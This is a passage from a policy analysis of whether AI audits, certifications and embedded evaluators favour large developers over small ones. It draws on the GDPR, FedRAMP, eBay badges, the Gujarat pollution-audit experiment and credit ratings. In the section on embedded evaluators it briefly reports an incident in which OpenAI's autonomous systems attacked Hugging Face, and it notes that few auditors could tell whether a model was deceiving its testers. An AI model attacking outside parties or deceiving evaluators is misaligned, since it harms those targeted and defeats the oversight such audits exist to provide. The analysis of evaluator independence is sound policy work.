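Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) found in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* that the burden of regulation does not always shrink as firms grow, although these cases might suggest that it does. They estimated the share of each employer's wage bill that goes to compliance. To do this, they combined data on workers' occupations at individual American workplaces from 2002 to 2014 with information about how much of each occupation's work consists of complying with government rules.

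The average share was 1.34 per cent. It rose with firm size, peaked at around 500 employees and then declined. If compliance costs were mostly fixed and every firm had the same duties, the share would be highest at the smallest employers and fall from there. A likely explanation is that many American rules, including parts of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on company accounts, exempt small firms, while the largest firms can spread the cost over more output. Mid-sized firms are too large for the exemptions but too small to spread the cost as widely.

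The study counts only employees' wages. A firm with 20 workers is more likely to pay an outside accountant or lawyer than to employ one, so the study may understate its compliance costs, which may partly explain why the burden appears to peak among mid-sized firms. The figures also leave out companies that never opened. A firm can have high compliance costs without losing market share, so the study is evidence about costs and leaves the effect on competition open.

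Mandatory rules may burden medium-sized firms the most, a risk that a simple comparison of small and large firms would miss. Medium-sized firms are often the closest to challenging the leaders. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar pattern among AI developers, because it would exempt the smallest from audits, while a mid-size lab would spend a much larger share of its budget on verification than a leading one.

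### Which AI rules resemble these cases?

The four industries differ in three features that seem to affect competition.

| Case | Are small firms exempt? | Is approval needed first? | Are certifiers scarce? | What happened to competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No | No | No certifier required | Leaders gained share at first; lasting effect uncertain |
| American drugs | No | Yes, before sale | One public agency | Small firms' research suffered; the largest firms gained |
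| European medical devices | No | Yes, for most devices | Yes | Long queues; effect on market shares unmeasured |
| American cement | Not in practice | Yes, permits for new plants | No private certifier required | Fewer entrants; existing producers gained |

The drug and cement rules both required approval in advance, and those two cases also have the best evidence of a lasting advantage for large or established firms. The GDPR had no size exemption either, yet most of the measured rise in concentration disappeared within months. Four cases cannot prove a general rule, and drug trials and cement plants are expensive for reasons unrelated to regulation. But the pattern makes sense, because a firm can often absorb costs once it has customers, and a firm waiting for approval doesn't have any yet.

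The American AI audits have little in common with the drug and cement rules. Illinois exempts smaller developers, and its audit does not hold up a release. If auditors are scarce, fees will rise and some large developers may miss a deadline, but their models can stay on sale. The FRONTIER Act would postpone its IVO requirement until a licensed organisation had room for a client. This avoids the EU's mistake with medical devices, where manufacturers' deadline arrived before there were enough certifiers. The bill's yearly audit has no such condition, so a shortage of auditors could still be expensive for medium-sized developers.

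The EU's rules for general-purpose models are closer to the GDPR. They have no revenue threshold and mostly require documentation and testing that developers carry out themselves. If the GDPR is a guide, the greater danger is that cautious business customers will switch to the best-known developers, at least for a while.

High-risk AI products in Europe have more of the troublesome features. The AI Act offers small companies simpler paperwork and lower fees, but it does not exempt them from the conformity assessment before sale. Most can assess themselves and so avoid a queue, but a start-up that makes software for reading medical scans often needs certification from a notified body. It would face all three features at once, and certifiers are already overstretched. This would mostly benefit established makers of medical software and scanners, since the large AI laboratories would have to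 join the same queue to sell such a product.

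## Do seals and purchasing certificates help or hurt small firms?

A certificate that no law requires can win customers for a small firm, or shut the firm out if large customers insist on one. Evidence of these effects comes from eBay's badges for good sellers, quality certificates in American manufacturing and the security checks that the US government expects of its suppliers.

### A badge that became harder to earn

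eBay used to award a "Powerseller" badge to sellers with high sales and good ratings. In September 2009 it switched to a "Top Rated Seller" badge, which also required a very low rate of complaints. The new badge brought a 20 per cent discount on eBay's commission and a higher place in search results. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10 per cent to 4 per cent.

In *Raising the Bar*, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) used eBay's internal records to compare about 400 product categories. The new rules disqualified up to half of the badged sellers in some categories and less than a tenth in others, so the less affected categories served as a comparison group. They measured a seller's quality by the share of transactions that earned positive feedback.

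They expected the change to help the best sellers, because the new badge set them further apart from other sellers. They expected it to help the worst sellers too, because some fairly good sellers now had no badge either, so buyers had less reason to distrust a seller without one. Sellers in the middle, who could have earned the old badge but not the new one, would lose.

Prices moved as predicted. Within three months, sellers who had never had a badge were charging about 2.7 per cent more than before, relative to the average price of the same product. Sellers who kept their badge were charging about 5.4 per cent more, and those who lost it were charging slightly less. More sellers entered the categories that had lost the most badges, but this effect faded after six months. The average quality of new entrants also rose and stayed higher for the rest of the year.

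The American Economic Association's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), a summary of the published version, reports more entry by both very good and very poor sellers. But in the 2019 draft, only the improvement among the top fifth of entrants was statistically significant. The evidence that a harder-to-earn badge attracts excellent newcomers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it attracts poor ones. Existing sellers mostly behaved as before. In the first three months, only those who had lost their badge and soon regained it clearly improved.

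About 87 per cent of the "entrants" were established eBay sellers moving into a new category. Sellers new to eBay could not start with a badge because they first needed a sales record. Hui and colleagues found similar patterns in both groups, but the study is more about existing firms expanding than about start-ups.

The result suggests that an easily obtained AI seal may harm small firms more than a demanding one. A start-up without the seal looks careless if almost every established vendor has it, but lacking it means little if only a few excellent vendors do. The comparison has limits, since eBay sellers earned their badge through good service over time and didn't have to pay for it. A start-up can get an AI certificate without years of sales, but it has to pay for it.

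### Quality certificates in manufacturing

A certificate under ISO 9000, a family of quality management standards, shows that a factory has procedures for controlling quality and follows them, but certification does not involve testing the products. Terlaak and King (2006), in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, followed American manufacturing facilities from 1988 to 1998 and found that they grew faster after certification. Improvements in how the factories operated did not account for the growth, so the certificate probably worked by reassuring buyers. The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to get information about their suppliers.

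An unknown AI start-up is in much the same position as those hard-to-judge suppliers, so this is some of the best evidence that a certificate can help a newcomer. But a supplier can be hard to judge without being small. Factories also chose when to apply, and managers who expected large orders had more reason to do so, so some of the growth might have happened anyway. Some of it may also have been business taken from uncertified competitors. If those were mostly small firms that could not afford the certificate, the growth would have made the market more concentrated.

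### FedRAMP and the price of selling to the government

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services for US government agencies. The requirement to use it applies to the agencies, so a company that doesn't want government customers can ignore it.

For *Cloud Security* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office asked 13 providers how much they had spent. Eight gave estimates, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. The low figures are misleading because four of the eight left out their own staff and contractors. One small business that included them, along with system upgrades, reported $3 million.

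Federal Times' *Average FedRAMP authorization costs $2.25M* (2016) reported that four providers had spent an average of $1.1 million on engineering, $400,000 on documents, $500,000 on outside assessors and $250,000 on reviews and updates. Monitoring cost another $1 million a year. At those prices, a provider would spend $5.25 million to get authorised and stay authorised for three years. If it kept 50 cents of every dollar of government sales before these costs, it would need $3.5 million of such sales a year to break even.

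Most providers also needed an agency to sponsor them, and several told GAO that sponsors were hard to find. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated that it had spent about $380,000 on each service it sponsored. An agency will more readily spend that on a Microsoft product than on one from a company its staff don't know, so the sponsor requirement may have deterred start-ups as much as the fees did.

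Small firms did obtain authorisation, though. FedRAMP (2018) counted more than 30 per cent of its providers as small businesses. The number of authorised services rose from 300 in April 2023 to 502 in spring 2026, according to MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services*.

These counts don't show how sales are divided, and there is no official figure for the large vendors' share. *Require FedRAMP to Track More Granular Metrics* (2020), from the American technology think tank ITIF, urged Congress to make the programme publish authorisation times by vendor size, to check that it was not a barrier to competition. FedRAMP's changelog (2026) records that it has since stopped showing how often agencies reuse each authorisation, which was the closest available measure of market share. Small firms probably have a smaller share of sales than of products. GovWin's *How are Small Businesses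 Faring in the Federal Cloud Market?* explains that they do best in software because supplying it is much cheaper than renting out computing power.

### What the 20x reform changed

In March 2025 FedRAMP announced 20x, a new route that replaces long written descriptions of security with measurable indicators and automated checks. Providers using it do not need a sponsor. By that August, an authorisation took about five weeks, down from more than a year, according to a government estimate in Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). FedRAMP completed 144 authorisations in fiscal 2025, up from 49 the year before.

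The new route can explain only a little of that increase, since the pilot produced 12 initial authorisations from 26 submissions. Officials had also sped up the old route, where FedRAMP (2025) reported that reviews now took 30 days or less from submission. Much of the earlier delay therefore came from the government's queue, not the security standard. Neither figure includes the time a company needs to prepare before submitting.

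Dropping the sponsor brought in new kinds of applicant. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* notes that tools for managing risk and compliance were the largest category in the pilot. FedRAMP has also offered an entry-level certificate, Class A, since August 2026. A company can apply with a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside accountant examines whether its security controls worked over several months. Many software start-ups already have one because business customers ask for it. After gaining a government customer, the company has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class (FedRAMP, 2026). The largest expense therefore comes after the first sale, when revenue can help pay for it.

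Buyers can make the same change on their own. In July 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs told its staff that a cloud company does not need an existing FedRAMP certificate to bid for or win a contract (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). The winner must supply its security documents afterwards.

Well-funded AI companies have been among the first to benefit. The search company Perplexity earned the first full 20x certificate at Class C, the middle level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). OpenAI and Google hold pilot certificates, and Anthropic has begun the process. Perplexity is much smaller than Google, but investors value it at billions of dollars. Only seven products had the entry-level certificate by early November, too few to show whether very small firms will use it. Nearly 100 products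 were in the queue for some form of 20x certificate.

### Defence suppliers

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the programme that the US Defense Department created after it found its contractors' self-attestations untrustworthy. It covers companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information, including subcontractors. The department's 2024 rule gave cost estimates by size of firm:

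| Requirement | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 self-assessment, each year | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| Level 2 self-assessment, over three years | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Level 2 outside certification, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |

Outside certification costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one. A machine shop with sales of $2 million pays about $35,000 a year, or 1.7 per cent of its revenue, while a company with sales of $1 billion pays 0.004 per cent.

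These figures cover only the assessment. The department left out the cost of meeting Level 2's 110 security requirements because contractors that handle this information had been required to meet them since the end of 2017. That is a reasonable way to measure what the new rule adds, but a small supplier that signed the old statements without doing the work now has to pay for the work as well as the assessment, and its total bill could be several times higher.

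There is no good evidence yet on how many suppliers have left because of CMMC. The requirements began to appear in contracts in November 2025, and the department scheduled wider use of outside certification for a year later. The number of small defence suppliers was already shrinking, and the department said in 2023 that it had fallen by more than 40 per cent in a decade. CMMC can't be the cause, because nearly all of that decline came before any contract required it, but the decline will make any later departures hard to attribute to the programme.

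A certificate requirement is a greater risk to a firm that depends on one buyer. A software company that fails to get FedRAMP authorization can still sell to private businesses, but a supplier that makes parts only for military aircraft has no other customers.

### Who holds AI certificates?

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is roughly the AI equivalent of the ISO 9000 quality standards. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as assigning responsibility, assessing risks and keeping records. A certificate covers these management practices, not the safety of any particular model.

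The largest companies were among the first to be certified. Amazon's cloud business announced a certificate covering a few of its AI services in November 2024, and Anthropic followed in January 2025. Microsoft has one for its Copilot assistant. But Synthesia, a London start-up that makes AI-generated videos, was certified in 2024, before Anthropic, so a company with a few hundred employees can evidently meet the standard. Nobody publishes a count of certificate holders by size, so it is unclear how many firms with ten or twenty employees have been certified.

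No developer holds a seal from an IVO designated by California, because the state has until 2028 to publish its criteria. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* predicts that companies will volunteer for verification to gain a trusted signal and legal clarity. Terlaak and King's results suggest that the signal would be most useful to developers that customers find hard to judge, if customers believe it.

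### How a voluntary seal becomes compulsory

A seal usually becomes compulsory gradually, and large firms' early purchases can start the process. Suppose a certificate costs $60,000 a year and a vendor makes 50 cents on each dollar of sales before that cost. To justify the expense, the vendor must gain or avoid losing $120,000 in sales, which is 6 per cent of sales for a vendor that sells $2 million a year but only 0.06 per cent for one that sells $200 million. The larger vendor may therefore buy the certificate before many customers ask for it. Once all the well-known vendors have one, customers lose little choice by requiring it. More customers then do so, until the small vendor has to buy one or lose most of its market.

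The customer's purchasing staff may ask for a certificate without caring much about it, because asking is easier than examining each vendor and protects them from blame if something goes wrong. Websites seem to have behaved similarly after the GDPR, when they dropped smaller suppliers and kept Google. A buyer that accepted other evidence, or gave the winning vendor a year to get certified, would avoid most of the harm to small vendors.

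Demand for certification can also spread to companies that never deal with the buyer directly. Defence contractors have to pass CMMC requirements on to many of their subcontractors. Since November 2026, FedRAMP's public listings have shown which outside services a certified product relies on, and which of those are certified. A small model developer whose customers sell to the government could therefore be publicly listed as uncertified, even if it never sought a government contract.

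Insurers can have the same effect as buyers. If an insurer charges an uncertified vendor $100,000 a year and a certified one $40,000, a $60,000 certificate pays for itself. If the insurer refuses to cover uncertified vendors, they need a certificate to sell to any customer that requires insurance.

Courts may turn a common practice into a standard of care. When someone sues over an accident, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable precautions, and it can treat what other firms do as evidence of what is reasonable. Courts can also require precautions that most firms don't take. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry did not supply them. A judge could reason the same way about an AI audit that was cheap and widely available. If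 audits cost millions, it would be harder to argue that a small developer was careless not to buy one.

### Protection from lawsuits

Legislators can speed this up by giving certified firms a legal advantage. An early draft of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. According to the law firm Pillsbury, certification would have given the developer an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, except where the harm came from intentional misconduct. Such a defence can defeat a claim even if everything the injured person alleges is true, and it is stronger than the presumption of reasonable care in another draft.

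Such a defence is worth more to a developer with more customers. Suppose a developer can expect to pay $2 per customer per year for harm caused by its AI products, and a certificate that defeats every claim costs $300,000 a year.

| Developer | Customers | Expected claims without a certificate | Certificate cost per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 million | $20 million | $0.03 |
| Small | 50,000 | $100,000 | $6.00 |

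A developer needs at least 150,000 customers before the certificate is worth buying. The large developer buys it and cuts its cost from $2 per customer to 3 cents. The small one would lose money by buying it, so it stays uncertified and keeps paying $2 per customer, even though its product may be just as safe. Injured customers of certified firms bear their own losses.

In practice, a large company would probably pay more for certification than a small one, and its lawyers would still have to argue about whether the defence applied. A small firm may also be willing to pay more than the average cost of lawsuits for protection against a single ruinous one. But a start-up with few assets could not pay a $50 million judgment anyway, so the protection may matter less to its owners than to its business customers, who could be sued instead. Those customers would have a good reason to choose a certified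 supplier.

The size of the advantage depends on the fee as well as the legal rule. If the certifier charged the small developer $50,000 instead of $300,000, the cost would fall to $1 per customer and certification would be worthwhile. California's final law removed most of the advantage by making an audit only one piece of evidence in court.

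## Can auditors be captured or become too few?

An auditor that depends on its client for income may report what the client wants to hear. This problem, called certification capture, can make an audit worthless even when the auditor is competent. Separately, if qualified auditors are scarce, the largest developers may take up their time. Both problems have occurred in other industries. In AI, the shortage is already visible, while the concern about capture rests mostly on how much control developers have over the people who examine them.

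### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly audit. Many must hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution on three visits and reports to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. In two industrial regions, it covered all 473 plants that had to hire a private auditor.

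Under the existing safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to work. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements properly, so some auditors were presumably making the numbers up.

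Duflo and colleagues changed how audits worked at half the plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat about a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

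Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. The new system made such false reports 80 per cent less likely. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, presumably because their owners expected the regulator to find out how much they polluted.

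The figures for particulate matter, a harmful form of air pollution, show how little a clean report could mean. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit when 59 per cent actually did. Out of 100 plants, 93 would pass, and at least 52 of those would be over the limit:

(59 − 7) ÷ 93 ≈ 56%

A plant that had passed its audit was almost as likely to break the limit as one picked at random.

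Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat checks or the better pay. Parts of the package would transfer to AI quite easily. A second evaluator can rerun a test on a saved copy of a model, which is simpler than remeasuring a chimney whose emissions may have fallen since the first visit. Repeating an auditor's judgement of a company's internal controls is harder, because two honest auditors might disagree.

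### Privacy seals and credit ratings

Certification can also attract untrustworthy firms. *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results* (Edelman, 2011) checked websites that paid for a privacy seal from a company called TRUSTe against the ratings of a service that tested sites for spam, spyware and similar abuses. About 5.4 per cent of the certified sites were untrustworthy, against 2.5 per cent of all tested sites. Edelman argues that this happened because the seal was easy to get and dubious sites had the most to gain from it. A stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau did not show the same pattern. The Federal Trade Commission later found that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it promised.

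Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and most of them charge the borrower. In the early 1970s, Moody's already charged the companies that issued bonds while Standard & Poor's still charged investors, and Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that Standard & Poor's ratings rose after it began to charge issuers in 1974, which closed the gap. Duflo and colleagues cite a later comparison of an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

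Auditors may treat their biggest clients most generously. He, Qian and Strahan (2012) found that American mortgage-backed securities sold by large issuers between 2004 and 2006 later lost more value than similar, equally rated ones from small issuers. This suggests that rating agencies had inflated the ratings of their biggest customers. A large AI developer could gain in the same way from a lenient auditor.

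Research on company auditing gives some reason to doubt that auditors go easier on large clients. Reynolds and Francis (2000) studied the largest American audit firms and found no sign that local offices were more lenient with clients that brought in more of their income. If anything, they were stricter, probably because a scandal at a large client would do the most damage to the auditor's reputation and lead to the most expensive lawsuits. How an auditor treats a large client depends on whether the income or the risk matters more to the auditor.

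### Four firms for the biggest companies

Company auditing also shows that a market can end up with very few auditors. Mergers and the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 reduced the eight leading firms of the 1980s to four: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2008 that these four audited 98 per cent of the roughly 1,500 largest public companies.

Among the smallest public companies, however, the four firms' share of audits fell from 44 per cent in 2002 to 22 per cent in 2006, after a new law on company accounts had greatly increased the amount of audit work. This fits the idea that busy auditors keep their staff for their biggest clients. Mid-sized and local firms took on the small companies, but many of those companies no longer had a well-known auditor. For an AI start-up trying to reassure a hospital or a bank, the auditor's reputation might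 provide most of the report's value.

The firms were hard to punish because there were so few of them. A criminal conviction had put Arthur Andersen out of business, and in 2005 American prosecutors settled a case against KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of putting it on trial. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of leaving only three firms. Independence rules can further limit a company's choice of auditor. A company that uses one of the four firms as a consultant may be unable to hire it as an auditor, and a second may work for the company's main competitor.

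### Who can examine a frontier model?

There are far fewer AI evaluators. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who helped devise the IVO model, wrote in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that the best independent work comes from a few small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These groups depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

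Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late, because a model can do damage inside the company while it is still in development. It cites an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research would gain work if evaluators had deeper access, but the incident supports its argument.

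Anthropic then went further than any developer had before when it announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto what the team publishes. OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, whom it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

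| Evaluator and host | What the evaluator gets | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot block a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with access limited to agreed topics | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own evidence, to use what employees say |
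| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on models used only inside the company |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from one very large training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study of the inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience; Goodfire publishes some findings |

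These terms leave the developers with a lot of control. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research may also explain publicly what limited its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

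NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who think the arrangements fall well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is normal for security flaws, but it also gives the company time to prepare its response to an embarrassing finding.

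METR's first reports on Anthropic are mixed evidence on independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR also said publicly that those models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds, which a captured auditor would probably have left out.

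However, the second report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That aim is reasonable, but the removal leaves readers to take METR's main conclusions largely on trust. Anthropic allowed METR to disclose the redactions and describe them in general terms, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

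Critics also point to personal and financial ties. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any power it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares an office building with some of them. Goodfire has a more direct commercial tie to OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator that might later sell itself to its client has a reason to stay on good terms with that client.

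### Can smaller labs get the same?

So far, the biggest companies have received the deepest examinations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and no smaller developer appears to have evaluators working inside it on similar terms. This focus makes sense because the most capable models are probably the most dangerous. These companies have to accept the inconvenience of hosting outside evaluators, but unlike smaller competitors, they can tell customers and governments that METR has examined them.

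Hosting evaluators would also be harder for a small lab. Six evaluators would equal 15 per cent of the staff at a lab with 40 employees, and 0.12 per cent at one with 5,000. The small lab would need secure workspace, staff to answer questions and lawyers to review drafts. A smaller evaluation team would reduce the burden, if an evaluator had one available.

Much larger firms are beginning to enter the business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, one of the world's largest consultancies, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, or at least $200 million a year on average. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year, Accenture's share would pay for at least 400 of them, compared with the six METR staff inside Anthropic.

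This could end the shortage, but it brings back the problem of dependence. Accenture earns money by helping businesses use AI, and in December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic to sell them products based on Claude. By Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should neither hold equity in the company it examines nor depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one partner, but a harsh report could still hurt its sales.

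The Illinois audit may not need many people. The law probably covers seven companies. If each audit took 5,000 to 20,000 hours a year, the range used earlier, all seven would take 35,000 to 140,000 hours, or roughly 20 to 80 full-time auditors. A big accounting firm could find that many staff. They could check whether a company had followed its written procedures, which is most of what Illinois requires, but few of them could tell whether a model was deceiving its testers.

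Specialists will also be needed for work other than audits. The law firm Cooley notes that Illinois requires large developers to use outside evaluators as part of their safety frameworks, in addition to hiring an auditor. If the same group did both jobs, it would be auditing a framework that relied on its own tests. Keeping the jobs separate would require more specialists than the field has now.

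### Would the proposed rules keep auditors independent?

The Gujarat experiment offers a useful comparison for the American rules.

| Change made in Gujarat | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else assigns the auditor | No | No | No, but the developer must choose a licensed organisation |
| Flat fee from a central pool | No, but the fee cannot depend on the result | No, but the fee cannot depend on the result | No; regulations would set conflict-of-interest rules |
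| Random repeat checks | No | No | No, but officials could order another assessment |
| Reward for accuracy | No | No | Loss of licence for missing a serious failure |

Banning fees that depend on the result prevents only the crudest kind of influence. An auditor on a fixed fee still wants next year's contract, and the Gujarat auditors reported good results without being offered a bonus for them. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives also forbids a developer from hiring a yearly auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The bill does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting partnership would count.

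The rules for IVOs are stricter. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and report where its money comes from. It would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This resembles Gujarat's reward for accuracy, but in Gujarat the repeat visits caught errors within weeks. A catastrophic risk may materialise only once or never, so a lenient IVO could keep its licence for years.

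The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Without this protection, few organisations might enter the business, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But fear of lawsuits may be partly why company auditors are strict with large clients, and the bill would remove most of that fear for IVOs.

Random assignment would be practical for a handful of developers. An agency could draw from a pool of qualified auditors, leaving out any with a conflict of interest. Stein and colleagues suggest a similar pool that matches auditors to jobs by expertise, which would suit highly technical work better than a pure lottery. In either case, the developer could no longer threaten to switch auditors.

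Central payment could also reduce the fixed-cost disadvantage of smaller developers. In the earlier cost comparison, the leading lab and the mid-size lab together paid $22 million for outside audits. If they paid that amount through a common fund in proportion to revenue, the mid-size lab would pay about $55,000 instead of $2 million. Neither Illinois nor the federal bill provides for this.

A government could also do the testing itself. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, while private auditors under public supervision handle company procedures and security. In their case studies, governments tend to do more of the auditing where the risks are severe and the information is sensitive, as in aviation, but the studies don't show how well that auditing works. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds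 of public employees for AI.

Hadfield objects that the right tests do not exist yet, and that licensing private verifiers would attract more money and talent to invent them. Hadfield is hardly neutral, having helped originate the IVO idea, but a government agency would struggle to match the salaries at AI companies. A public tester can also become the subject of a political dispute. In June 2026 the federal government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model days after launch, and Anthropic complained that officials had shown almost none of their evidence. A small developer would find it much harder to fight such an order.

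### Strict licences and scarce auditors

Most people who understand frontier models well have worked at the companies that build them, so a strict reading of "independent from the AI industry" could disqualify many of the best candidates. Gyges argues that under accountants' standards, METR might have to recuse itself from Anthropic. If a regulator agreed, it would lose one of the few groups able to do the work. OpenAI's protocols take a milder approach, with cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts.

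The bill would let a licensed IVO hire specialist subcontractors, who would have to meet the same rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest. Small evaluation groups could then contribute without building a whole organisation, but they might come to depend on a few large licence holders, much as small drug inventors came to depend on big companies for their final trials. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out. That would give Congress early warning of a bottleneck like the one among Europe's medical-device certifiers.

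Licensing more auditors does not guarantee better audits. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as the rating agency Fitch took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. In Lizzeri's theory, described earlier, competition can instead lead certifiers to reveal more. The results may differ because companies can shop around for flattering ratings. Competition on price also seems to have made the Gujarat audits worse, since the cheapest reports were priced below the cost of honest measurement.

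A regulator could avoid much of this by licensing more auditors and assigning them to developers itself. Auditors would then compete on accuracy to stay in the pool, and none would gain clients by being lenient. Assignment would also make it safer to license auditors fairly generously, because an auditor with minor ties to one developer could still examine the others.

### What weak auditing does to competition

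If auditors are lenient mainly towards their biggest clients, the leading developers can spend less on precautions than a smaller developer with a stricter auditor and still get a clean report. In the earlier cost comparison, the leading lab's audit fees were ten times the mid-size lab's. An auditor would therefore have much more reason to give the leading lab the benefit of the doubt, unless a scandal there would do proportionately more damage.

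Lenience towards every developer would be less obviously unfair, but it could still favour the famous ones. Once customers learn that nearly every developer passes, they have no reason to pay more for a certified product and go back to judging companies by reputation. An unknown developer that had taken real precautions would have paid for a certification that doesn't help customers distinguish it from careless developers. In the earlier market model, compliance costs that brought no added trust increased the famous firm's share of sales.

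## Do the largest developers shape the rules in their own favour?

The companies that would undergo AI audits help to write the rules, so they partly determine how strict the audits become. The largest developers have a lot of influence, but they want different things, and audit duties have disappeared from bills more often than they have become law. This record fits better with the view that most companies try to lighten the rules they will have to follow than with the claim that the largest developers back verification to shut out smaller competitors.

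### What the companies ask for

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published plans for federal rules in June 2026, and Anthropic's is the strictest of the three. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes that developers test their models for four catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report and publish a review of it, including any disagreements. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators. The Gujarat experiment on pollution audits included both random assignment and central payment.

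The framework lists several ways to block a dangerous model but does not choose one. An agency might forbid further releases until a developer had corrected a violation, or it might have to persuade a court first. A missing evaluation would count as a violation, so a developer that could not find a qualified evaluator might be unable to release its next model. European makers of medical devices faced much the same problem.

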